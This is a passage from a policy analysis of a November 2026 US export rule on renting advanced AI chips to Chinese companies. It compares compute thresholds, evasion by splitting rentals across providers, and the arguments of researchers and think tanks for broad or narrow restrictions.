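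Leon also relays a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia has had server makers hold back deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's new list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers about this. The new rule requires licenses in all four countries, so a pause while companies work out who qualifies isn't surprising and doesn't show that Nvidia expects BIS to refuse licenses. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment. Nvidia also warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could give the US government broader control over cloud services and expose companies to legal action.

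Some cloud companies in Asia are now looking for American customers. Leon reports that sellers are trying to find other customers for thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants, and that the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month. Prices would likely fall if Chinese customers had to leave the market, but new supply or weaker demand elsewhere could also explain a one-month drop. One industry reaction to Nvidia's earlier limit was that it "will definitely hurt business", and a complete ban would presumably hurt providers with Chinese tenants more.

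China objected within two days of the announcement. Its Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States went ahead, but didn't say what they would be. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also criticized the rule, and that China called it "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for US laws that bind companies in other countries.

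The criticism describes the rule accurately, since a Malaysian company may now need Washington's permission to rent its own servers to a customer from Shanghai. The United States claims this authority based on the chips' origin, as it does with its other export controls. The Chinese warning came days before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so both governments also had a reason to bargain over the rule. The rule was still in effect on 1 December, when Holland & Knight published its analysis.

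## How a rule can measure the size of a rented cluster

The November 2026 rule bases its limit on how much computing power covered companies can use at one time. Other US rules have used different measures, and each measure singles out different data centers and tenants. BIS wants to keep covered companies from using large volumes of rented chips to train advanced models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A measure that fits this purpose would catch large training runs, leave most other work alone, and give a number that someone can check before a run ends.

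### Five things to count

The table compares five measures. For the training run, the conversion to H100s assumes 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. For power, it assumes about 10.2 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, which is Nvidia's stated maximum, plus 20 percent for cooling and other equipment.

| What officials count | Threshold | Who can measure it | When they know | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
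| Chips accessible at one time | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (2026 rule) | The data center operator | When the tenant signs | 758 |
| Chips received in a year | 26,900,000 TPP per customer (AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | The buyer; each supplier knows only its own shipments | With each order | About 1,700 |
| Operations in one training run | 10²⁶ (Executive Order 14110, revoked) | The developer; the cloud provider can estimate | As a plan beforehand, as a total at the end | About 32,500 |
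| Electrical power | 10 megawatts (BIS guidance, May 2025) | The operator and its electricity supplier | Often months before the chips arrive | About 6,500 |
| A tenant's share of the data center | More than 50% (BIS's reading of its 2023 rule) | The operator | When the tenant signs, but it can change later | No fixed number |

These thresholds have different consequences. Exceeding 12 million TPP or a 50 percent share can trigger a license requirement, while a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP without a license. The executive order required only a report. The 10-megawatt threshold, according to National Law Review, identified the data centers that BIS wanted exporters to scrutinize.

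The operator can count accessible chips from the contract before the tenant runs anything, but the count doesn't include how long the tenant rents them. A Chinese university that rents 800 H100s for one day is over the limit, while a company that rents 750 for three years is under it, even though the company can do about a thousand times as much computing. The count is also the same for every use except recommender systems. A company that rents 400 B200s to run a shopping assistant is over the limit even if it never trains a model.

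The meaning of "access" is also unclear for customers who rent on demand. A customer might have a quota of 1,000 GPUs but be running only 50. A cautious operator would count the full quota, and might reduce it.

An annual limit on purchases is hard to apply because a supplier has to know what the buyer has ordered from other suppliers. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed any number of shipments as long as the year's total stayed under the limit, according to Mondaq. Suppliers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to JD Supra, which would have let BIS keep a tally of the bigger orders. But a buyer that used its full allowance three years running would have had 80.7 million TPP, and one that ordered in December and again in January could have had two years' allowance within weeks. Counting purchases also doesn't show who rents the chips.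 A phone company building a chatbot for local customers would use up its allowance as fast as one renting every chip to Beijing.

Of the five measures, the number of operations used in training is the closest to what officials worry about, since models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. But a license has to come before the rental, when the developer can only say how many operations it plans to use. The measure works better in a rule about finished models, because the developer then knows the total. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, required a license to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

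A count of training operations also misses anyone who uses a finished model to do harm. BIS listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its concerns for the 2026 rule, and an attacker could run thousands of copies of an existing model without training one. A single threshold also doesn't suit every kind of model. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

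Power is the easiest of the five for outsiders to observe, because a data center needs a grid connection and cooling equipment. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The two figures would be more useful together. If a site has imported 5,000 GPUs but draws only enough power for 500, the rest may have gone somewhere else.

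A 10-megawatt limit is a crude measure of a rented cluster, though. It covers a large web-hosting center with hardly any AI chips but misses a cluster at the 12 million TPP limit, which draws about 1.2 megawatts with H100s or about 0.7 with Nvidia's GB200 racks. A power limit also allows more computing as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts can power roughly 100 million TPP of H100s or 180 million TPP of GB200s.

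A tenant's share of a data center can change even if the tenant rents the same number of chips. Suppose a Chinese company rents 450 of a data center's 1,000 identical GPUs. If the operator retires 200 of the others, the company's share rises from 45 to 56 percent. BIS's wording, as quoted by Holland & Knight, refers both to "total compute" and to the data center's "computing capacity", which suggests a share of everything installed. If BIS meant a share of what customers are using, a tenant using 30 percent of the installed GPUs would have a 60 percent share when only half of them are in use.

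The share is reasonable evidence of whom the operator bought the chips for, which is the question under the 2023 rule, but it indicates very little about the size of the cluster. The AI Diffusion Rule used a share for a more suitable purpose. It required some approved companies to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, a condition that still worked however large the company became.

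### What 12 million TPP is in hardware

BIS didn't say how many chips its limit represents, so National Law Review calculated the number for several products. The table gives those figures and adds one for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, based on Nvidia's specifications.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
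| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 4 |
| Vera Rubin rack (72 GPUs) | About 10.1 million | 2 |

A cluster of newer chips reaches the limit with fewer chips because each one is faster. The lower count doesn't by itself make the limit stricter, since 334 B200s perform about as many 16-bit operations per second as 758 H100s.

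The B300 is an exception. Its highest TPP, the one that counts, comes from the 4-bit format, which developers use mostly for running finished models. In the 8-bit and 16-bit formats more common in training, the B300 is about as fast as the B200, so a tenant that trains in those formats gets about a third less computing under the limit if it rents B300s instead of B200s. TPP also doesn't measure memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can serve large models faster.

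Tenants that rent whole racks can only add computing power in large steps. Four GB200 racks come to 10.4 million TPP and five to 13 million. A covered company can still rent one Vera Rubin rack without exceeding the limit, but a future rack only a fifth faster would exceed it. If the limit stayed the same, a data center would then need a license to rent even one rack of the newest chips to a covered company.

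BIS will also have to decide which trends to adjust the limit for. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, they will use 25 times as much compute in two years, and a cluster at a fixed limit will fall behind them by that factor. This is a reason to raise the limit, while improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model.

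### A training run just over the limit

A cluster of 758 H100s, running for 90 days at 40 percent of its peak speed, performs

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, 43 times as many. The table shows how long the 758 chips would need to repeat the training of four models. For the Chinese models, training compute is six operations times the parameters active for each token times the number of tokens, both of which the developers published. The figures for the other two are Epoch AI's estimates.

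| Model | Training compute | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | About 115 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 127 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 53 years |

BIS has therefore set its limit far below what training a leading US model requires, and close to what training a leading Chinese model required in 2024 and 2025. A covered company that stayed just under the limit could still repeat one of those Chinese training runs in about four months, plus time for the experiments that come before a final run. Newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3 probably took more computing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish computing figures for their latest models.

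DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. A cluster of that size has about 32.4 million TPP, so a foreign data center renting it to DeepSeek today would need a license. If DeepSeek stayed under the limit, the training run would take about 2.7 times as long. That delay would matter to a company racing its competitors, but the company could still finish the run.

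Several Chinese and American developers publish their models' parameters, and a company that adapts one of these models to a particular task usually needs a small fraction of the original training compute. The limit would hardly affect that work.

INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta shows how much the choice of measure matters. The Shanghai company reportedly rented 32 GB200 racks from the Indonesian phone company Indosat. The table applies all five thresholds to these racks, assuming that they arrived in one year and that each draws 120 kilowatts, plus another 20% for cooling.

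| Measure | INF Tech's racks | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips accessible at one time | 82.9 million TPP | 6.9 times the limit |
| Chips received in a year | 82.9 million TPP | 3.1 times the allowance |
| Operations in a 90-day run | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | About a sixth |
| Electrical power | About 4.6 megawatts | Less than half |
| Share of the data center | All 32 racks | Depends on what else is in the building |

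An official who looked only at power or at the 10²⁶ threshold would have ignored this cluster, even though someone could use it to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in less than three weeks. None of the five measures shows whether INF Tech used the racks for finance and health care, as it said it planned to.

### Adding up one customer or the whole site

Section 744.24 requires a license if a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese startups each rent 40 H100s at the same site. Each has only about 630,000 TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. The data center would need a license if the limit applies to their combined total, but not if it applies to each startup separately.

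Lawyers' descriptions of the rule differ on whether it counts covered companies' access together or separately. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered companies, in the plural, receive at a data center or across linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on what a data center provides to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company". *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, in National Law Review, also uses the singular. Neither of those two articles discusses this wording, so the singular may be a convenient way to summarize the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) addresses the question and concludes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve it.

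The wording better fits adding up the TPP for all covered tenants, because it refers to what the data center provides and to which companies. But the rule defines aggregate TPP only as the sum of the TPP of the chips in a group, and doesn't specify whose chips belong in the group. Morrison Foerster lists this as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments to BIS. Until BIS clarifies the point, operators are safest counting all their covered tenants together, because a site whose total is under the limit complies on either reading.

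Adding up the whole site makes the rule easier to enforce. If a Beijing company rents through ten subsidiaries, the operator has to recognize each one as a covered company, but it doesn't have to discover that they share an owner. If BIS counted each tenant separately, the company could avoid the limit by keeping each subsidiary just under it, unless the operator connected them.

But a site total doesn't measure the size of any one tenant's cluster. The 20 startups couldn't combine their chips without the operator's help, and none of them could train a large model on 40 H100s. How much computing power a tenant could rent would also depend on its neighbors. If one startup already has 7 million TPP, an operator that wants to avoid applying for a license can offer the next one less than 5 million. The operator would probably drop small tenants first because they bring in less money, even though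 they are the least likely to be training anything dangerous.

If a large cloud provider runs its regions around the world as one system, BIS might treat all its foreign sites as linked. Under the reading that adds all customers' chips together, its covered customers at those sites would share a single allowance of 333 B200s, while 20 small, unconnected providers would each have their own. The rule could therefore push Chinese demand toward smaller companies, which may have fewer staff to investigate who owns a customer.

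Operators also need to decide how to count shared chips. Suppose two covered startups use the same 200 B200s, one by day and the other by night. Adding their contracts gives 14.4 million TPP, but the chips have only 7.2 million. Because aggregate TPP is a sum over chips, it makes more sense to count each chip once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document their method.

A rule can define a cluster more precisely. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report large clusters. It provisionally defined these as machines in one data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. It would take about 100,000 H100s, running at 16-bit precision, to reach that peak. BIS could use the same kind of definition with a much lower threshold for operations per second and apply it to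 each customer. The 20 startups could then each rent their 40 GPUs.

Under such a definition, the operator would have more to verify. The operator can join two groups of servers by changing network settings, so an inspector would need records of those settings as well as a list of contracts. The definition would also exclude chips at separate sites, even though developers can now train models across several sites.

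### Splitting demand between providers

A company that wants more than 12 million TPP can rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected providers. If each provider rents it up to 757 H100s, the company would need three providers to match the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3, seven to match the TPP of INF Tech's racks, and 43 to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Splitting is therefore fairly easy for a company that wants a few times the limit, but nearly unmanageable for one trying to match the largest American training runs.

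These numbers apply only if each provider has no other covered tenants. If BIS counts all covered tenants at a site together, Chinese companies will compete for room under the same limit, and each will need more providers. A company that splits its cluster across providers also has to pass more identity checks, copy its data to more places and train more slowly across sites. Splitting is much easier if the company only wants to serve a finished model.

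A company could also split its training over time, which requires no second provider. If it kept 757 H100s for three years, it could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than GPT-4's training took. Few developers would want to spend three years on one model, since competitors would have overtaken them by the end, but they could still use the chips to train a series of smaller models. BIS could close this gap by also limiting the chip-hours a customer uses in a year, since providers already record chip-hours for billing.

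A total just under 12 million TPP is weaker evidence of evasion than a string of bank deposits just below the reporting limit, because an operator that wants to avoid needing a license has good reason to stay below that threshold.

To find a customer that has split its demand, providers could compare their lists of large customers by private set intersection, as Egan and Heim proposed. In one common version, each provider turns a customer's identifier, such as a company registration number, into another number, h, and scrambles it with a secret key. The providers exchange their scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. If the keys are a and b, then

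(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ,

so a customer on both lists ends up as the same number, whichever provider scrambled it first. Neither provider can read the entries that don't match.

The providers would have to agree on how large a customer must be to go on their lists. Suppose the limit applied to each customer's total across all providers. A customer is matched only if it appears on two lists, so it could rent 757 H100s from one provider and stay just below the cutoff at all the others. If providers listed everyone with at least half the limit, or 379 H100s, a customer could collect as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3 from five providers without being noticed. If they listed everyone with at least a tenth, or 76 H100s, the customer would need 19 providers. The lower cutoff makes evasion much harder, but it puts many more ordinary companies on the lists.

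A match shows only that two providers have the same customer. To add up the chips it rents, they would still need to share the amounts with each other or a regulator, or use a related method that reveals only the sum. A dishonest provider could list companies it hoped to win as customers, to find out whether a competitor already served them. An auditor could deter this by comparing the list with the provider's contracts.

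Under the current rule, a match would not by itself show a violation, because renting from independent providers doesn't seem to link their data centers. BIS would have to apply the limit to each customer's total before such comparisons could help enforce it. That total would have to include everything that companies with the same ultimate parent rent anywhere.

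## Whether to restrict renting broadly, narrowly or only when risks appear

In December 2023, Heim and Egan told BIS that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, and that the government should use this advantage against a few dangerous customers. They advised against shutting out whole countries at that stage. The November 2026 rule is broader, because it can require a license for renting to any covered company, even one under no suspicion. Much of the dispute is about whether the US government would notice a dangerous customer in time to stop it.

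### Control after delivery

The table gives Heim and Egan's comparison of selling and renting. The last column adds the main practical weakness of each control on rented chips.

| What a government wants to control | Chips sold | Chips rented | Weakness of the rental control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | It controls the first destination but not resale | The provider can refuse customers from a country | Customers can rent through foreign subsidiaries |
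| User | It controls only the first sale | The provider can keep checking who the customer is | Resellers and front companies can hide the user |
| Use | No control after the sale | The provider knows how much computing the customer uses | The provider normally can't see what the customer is building |
| Changes over time | No control after export | The provider can reduce or stop service | The customer may already have copied its model |

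A government loses much of its control over chips after they are sold, because no provider can switch off the ones that are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

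RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) used the same comparison to oppose a deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for giving the US government 15 percent of the revenue. It proposed that Nvidia instead sell its chips to US cloud companies, which would rent them to Chinese customers, so that two American companies would earn money instead of one. The United States could also use each contract renewal to negotiate, whereas a customer that buys chips comes back only every three or four years.

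Renewals may be less frequent than that argument assumes. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The provider can still cut off service during a contract, but it is often a local company there, and the US government can't make that decision for it.

### Watch first, restrict later

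Heim and Egan wanted providers to start KYC checks at 10²⁶ operations and to refuse that much computing to companies on the Entity List. Below the threshold, US providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing customers in each region were contracting for. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals could mean that a developer was splitting up a training run, or that Chinese companies were moving minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. Commerce could then tighten the rules.

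They argued against banning a whole country from renting because a ban would reduce US providers' market share, encourage China to develop its own technology and send customers to countries with weaker rules. They also thought existing models hadn't shown dangers serious enough to justify a ban. American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, and Executive Order 14110 required them to give the government their safety test results. US officials would therefore learn about new dangers early and could restrict Chinese customers quickly.

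The government never built the warning system this plan needed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce's proposal for identity checks stalled. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called the lack of oversight of cloud companies a "glaring gap". *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports that if providers track how much Chinese companies rent, they don't publish it or, as far as King knows, tell the government. For most of this period the United States neither restricted nor monitored rentals, so its experience provides little evidence of how well the full plan would have worked.

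Officials also seem to think some American models are now dangerous enough to restrict. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a letter from the Secretary of Commerce that required a license to export or transfer the American developer Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. This is close to the kind of evidence Heim and Egan wanted to wait for.

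It isn't clear whether the two researchers have changed their minds. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists the "rent, not sell" article in a collection of commentary by Egan, Heim and three others, without saying who wrote which piece. If it is theirs, they still preferred renting to selling in August 2025, but the article was about the H20 and doesn't show whether they would support the November 2026 rule. They left room for something like that rule in their original comment, writing that a move by developers from US clouds to less regulated places might justify a "more muscular export control approach". Chinese companies' large rentals in Southeast Asia arguably meet that condition.

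### CSET's objections

CSET, the Georgetown research center, was more skeptical of controls. Its *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) concluded that restricting cloud access for Chinese entities did not appear feasible. In its comment to BIS, CSET (2024) argued that the drawbacks of restricting US providers would outweigh the benefits.

CSET expected China's laws to limit Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds. Under the Data Security Law, a company needs a security review before it sends "important data" abroad, and companies working for the Chinese military would usually not get permission. They would also avoid foreign clouds for fear of spying. These are good reasons to doubt that the People's Liberation Army trains its most sensitive models in Malaysia. They are less relevant to commercial language models, which developers train largely on public text. A commercial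 developer could also train a model abroad and supply it to the military later.

CSET's argument about foreign competition has held up better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world cloud market in early 2023, but the Indian company Yotta had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000. A restriction on US providers alone would have sent Chinese customers to companies like Yotta. INF Tech and Tencent did rent from foreign providers, although US law didn't prevent them from using American ones. BIS's 2026 rule addresses this problem by applying to the chips even when a foreign provider rents them out, so Yotta would also need a license if it rented enough of them to covered companies.

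CSET also warned that restricting rentals would deprive US officials of a source of information about Chinese AI. It suggested that providers could instead report how much computing Chinese customers used. US intelligence agencies can already collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because of this surveillance. If so, allowing those rentals gave US agencies less information than CSET's argument suggests.

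### The case for a broad restriction

The simplest argument for restricting rentals is consistency, because a Chinese company considered too risky to receive a thousand B200s can do much the same training on a thousand rented ones. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule, saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argued that chip controls alone fall short and called for a ban on such rentals, customer checks and clear enforcement powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as a path of least resistance around the chip controls.

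The size of the gap matters more than the inconsistency. King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, and thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure. The higher figure is roughly all the computing power available for commercial rent. The lower figure is still about three times the highest total for the deals that journalists have described in detail, though it may include capacity that Chinese customers have reserved but can't use yet.

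IAPS says that renting 670,000 H100 equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60 percent, which implies that China has about 1.1 million without renting. Other estimates of China's total are higher. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million from the demand side. Rentals would add about a third to Epoch AI's total and about a quarter to ChinaTalk's, though ChinaTalk's may already include some rented chips, which would make the comparison less exact.

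Even a quarter would be valuable to companies that are short of chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* (2026) reports that shortages of computing power are holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese industry. Supporters of restriction argue that American developers would also lose customers if Chinese rivals used American chips to catch up.

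Restricting access only after a danger appears may also be too late. INF Tech's 2,304 GPUs could repeat the training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 18 days, so nearly ten such runs could finish before a six-monthly report arrived. Cutting off access at that point would not retrieve the models. Checks before the contract starts avoid this delay, but Heim and Egan's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt most runs of that size.

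Supporters also want Congress to make BIS's authority clear. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS wants it to cover managed training platforms too, because a Chinese developer could otherwise train the same model on the same chips through a platform. The House version appears to cover finished software, which could let BIS control foreigners' use of American AI models online. IAPS sees a possible benefit, since officials could stop relying on powers that don't fit AI models, but it urges Congress to set clear limits.

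A broad law can be applied narrowly. The House bill would let officials restrict remote access to an item if its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS could use that power against every Chinese company or only against those training the largest models.

### What a restriction costs

Industry's main objections are lost revenue, the cost of checking customers, and competition from providers that use Chinese chips. Most of the public evidence comes from analysts and law firms. The cloud companies don't publish how much they earn from renting AI chips to Chinese customers.

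Tan reports that Tencent's deal in Japan gave it access to 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion. For the whole market, King's lower figure and an illustrative price of $2 per H100 equivalent per hour give

670,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $11.7 billion a year.

Providers would lose less than this if they found other customers, which is easier when chips are scarce. Much of the loss would fall on companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that remote access legislation would probably limit innovation in the United States as well. Lower revenue could reduce American companies' investment, but American startups might find it easier to rent chips if Chinese customers left.

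The cost of customer checks depends heavily on the threshold. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that KYC cost financial companies in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022, but they expect a cloud scheme to cost far less because so few customers would reach 10²⁶ operations. A customer planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can also expect some questions. Renting 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the November 2026 threshold, costs only about $1.1 million a month at $2 per chip per hour, so BIS's rule makes companies investigate many more customers. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says the bill will probably require similar work, including records for individual transactions.

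Some foreign data centers might switch to Chinese chips to avoid these checks. Tan notes that the Southeast Asian market for data center space is growing much faster than the world average, and warns that countries there could adopt Chinese technical standards along with the chips. Switching is hard for now because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips for export. Their production depends partly on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, which is also scarce. A Malaysian provider that gave up Nvidia's chips in 2026 would probably struggle to replace them.

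Restrictions could strengthen Chinese chipmakers over time. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off chip sales pushes China to develop its own. Rental limits could do the same, because a Chinese developer that loses its foreign cluster has more reason to adapt its software to domestic chips. CSET explains that a larger user base helps chip designers gain expertise and build better software. But Beijing was already pushing its companies toward domestic chips, and more customers can't quickly fix a shortage of memory. The effect on Chinese production is therefore likely to be small in 2026 and could grow as supply improves.

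Retaliation could come sooner, and China has already threatened it. When the United States extended its controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. According to Tan, the restrictions were partly a reaction to US tariffs, and the two governments later agreed to a one-year truce.

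Tan also describes an argument for holding cloud controls in reserve because the United States can use them as a threat only once, and using them early could waste their effect. The argument seems too strong for a licensing system, because BIS can approve some rentals and later refuse others. But each refusal gives Chinese companies another reason to plan to do without American chips.

### Who could stop a training run

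The power to cut off access is useful only if the provider knows its customer, US authorities can compel the provider to act, and the provider acts before the customer has copied the model. The table compares three kinds of provider on these conditions.

| Provider | Knowledge of the customer | US legal reach | Ability to act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Usually knows who signed the contract, but may not trace the owners | Strong, through US courts and the company's headquarters | Can suspend service quickly once it decides to or receives an order |
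| Foreign GPU company | Often knows a large tenant well, unless a reseller stands between them | Mostly indirect, through penalties and its need for more US-controlled chips | Can suspend service quickly, but may resist while its government or lawyers argue with BIS |
| Data center built for one tenant | Knows the tenant from the start, but may not know whom the tenant works for | Depends on the owner and location | Can cut the power or network, but would lose all its rental income |

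A US cloud company does best overall because a US court can order it to shut down a server. An Indonesian company can shut one down just as fast, but BIS may have to threaten the company's future supply of chips to make it do so. That threat takes longer to have an effect than a court order.

Customer checks work best at data centers built for a single tenant, because BIS can require a license before the chips arrive. A later shutdown is least reliable there, because a tenant that runs the servers itself may notice an investigation and copy its work before losing access.

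Even a provider that meets all three conditions needs a reason to refuse a customer. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. The companies presumably knew who those customers were, but no US rule required them to refuse. KYC checks without a rule about whom to refuse would have improved the companies' records but not stopped the rentals.

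### US-run clouds and cooperation with other countries

The US government could let foreign customers rent advanced chips but steer those customers to American companies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* recommends renting out chips in US-based data centers as a safer way to earn income than exporting them. King estimates that US-based cloud providers already account for most of the supply, with about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, though that figure seems to include some buyers in an "other" category.

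The November 2026 rule partly steers demand this way by exempting US-headquartered companies from its license requirement for five countries. Heim and Egan feared that US cloud companies would transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape American rules, but the exemption reverses that incentive.

The same rule may lead Chinese customers to rent from data centers in the United States, which it doesn't cover. That would put their models within reach of American intelligence agencies. ByteDance reportedly accepted that risk when it rented from Oracle, but companies with more sensitive work might not.

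Other governments can do things BIS can't do well from Washington, such as searching their own company registers and inspecting data centers. Heim and Egan suggested that other governments adopt matching customer checks, starting with countries that have many data centers: the UK, EU members, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, but Heim and Egan thought the scheme would work better if its partners shared the goal.

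CSET considered such an agreement very difficult, because other countries would have to change their laws and export policies. Some would also have to accept lower revenue to enforce a restriction that mainly serves US security. Tan adds that the Biden administration's chip controls had already angered allies as well as rivals.

BIS has so far relied more on pressure. If a country tolerates evasion, Commerce could impose import restrictions or add companies to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. The five listed countries also have a reason to check data centers themselves, because BIS weighs their cooperation when it reviews licenses. Japan, where Tencent rented its chips, isn't on that list, so BIS has less to offer it in return for stricter checks. BIS could still share intelligence with Japan about who owns a suspicious tenant.

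### INF Tech under each design

The table shows how different designs would apply to Indosat's lease to INF Tech, which was not on the Entity List, if everyone told the truth and obeyed the rules.

| Design | What would have happened to the lease | Could the United States have stopped it later? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's position in 2024: no restriction, with possible reporting by US providers | It would have gone ahead, and Indosat would have reported nothing | Only by threatening Indosat's chip supply or making a new rule |
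| Heim and Egan's scheme in 2023, for US providers | It would have gone ahead, because Indosat is Indonesian | As above |
| The same scheme, if Indonesia had adopted it | A contract longer than about 18 months would have led to a KYC check, which INF Tech could have passed | Yes, with Indonesia's help |
| Tan's suggestion: customer audits above a threshold, and license review only for frontier-scale clusters | Possibly an audit, but probably no license review | Only if the audit found a problem |
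| Remote Access Security Act alone | It would have gone ahead until BIS wrote a rule under the Act | Yes, after BIS wrote one |
| November 2026 rule | The supplier would have needed a license, and BIS could have approved or refused it | Yes, by refusing licenses for later shipments |
| Chinese customers may rent only from US-run clouds | INF Tech would have had to find an American provider | Yes, by ordering the provider to stop |
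| Ban on renting advanced chips to any covered company | Indosat could not have rented to INF Tech at all | The question would not have arisen |

At 40 percent of their peak speed, these GPUs would need the 18 months shown in the table to reach 10²⁶ operations. Tan judged that INF Tech had orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model. That is fair if "frontier" means the largest American models. But leading Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 took far less computing to train, so a review limited to clusters large enough for the American models would miss much of the training that Chinese companies do.

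Whether the narrow designs failed here depends on their purpose. Heim and Egan wanted to stop dangerous users, and no public evidence shows that INF Tech was one. For someone who wants to slow China's AI industry as a whole, the size of the cluster and where the company is headquartered are enough to justify refusing the lease. BIS's case-by-case review doesn't settle which purpose matters more, so its officials could approve or refuse INF Tech's lease depending on which one they applied.
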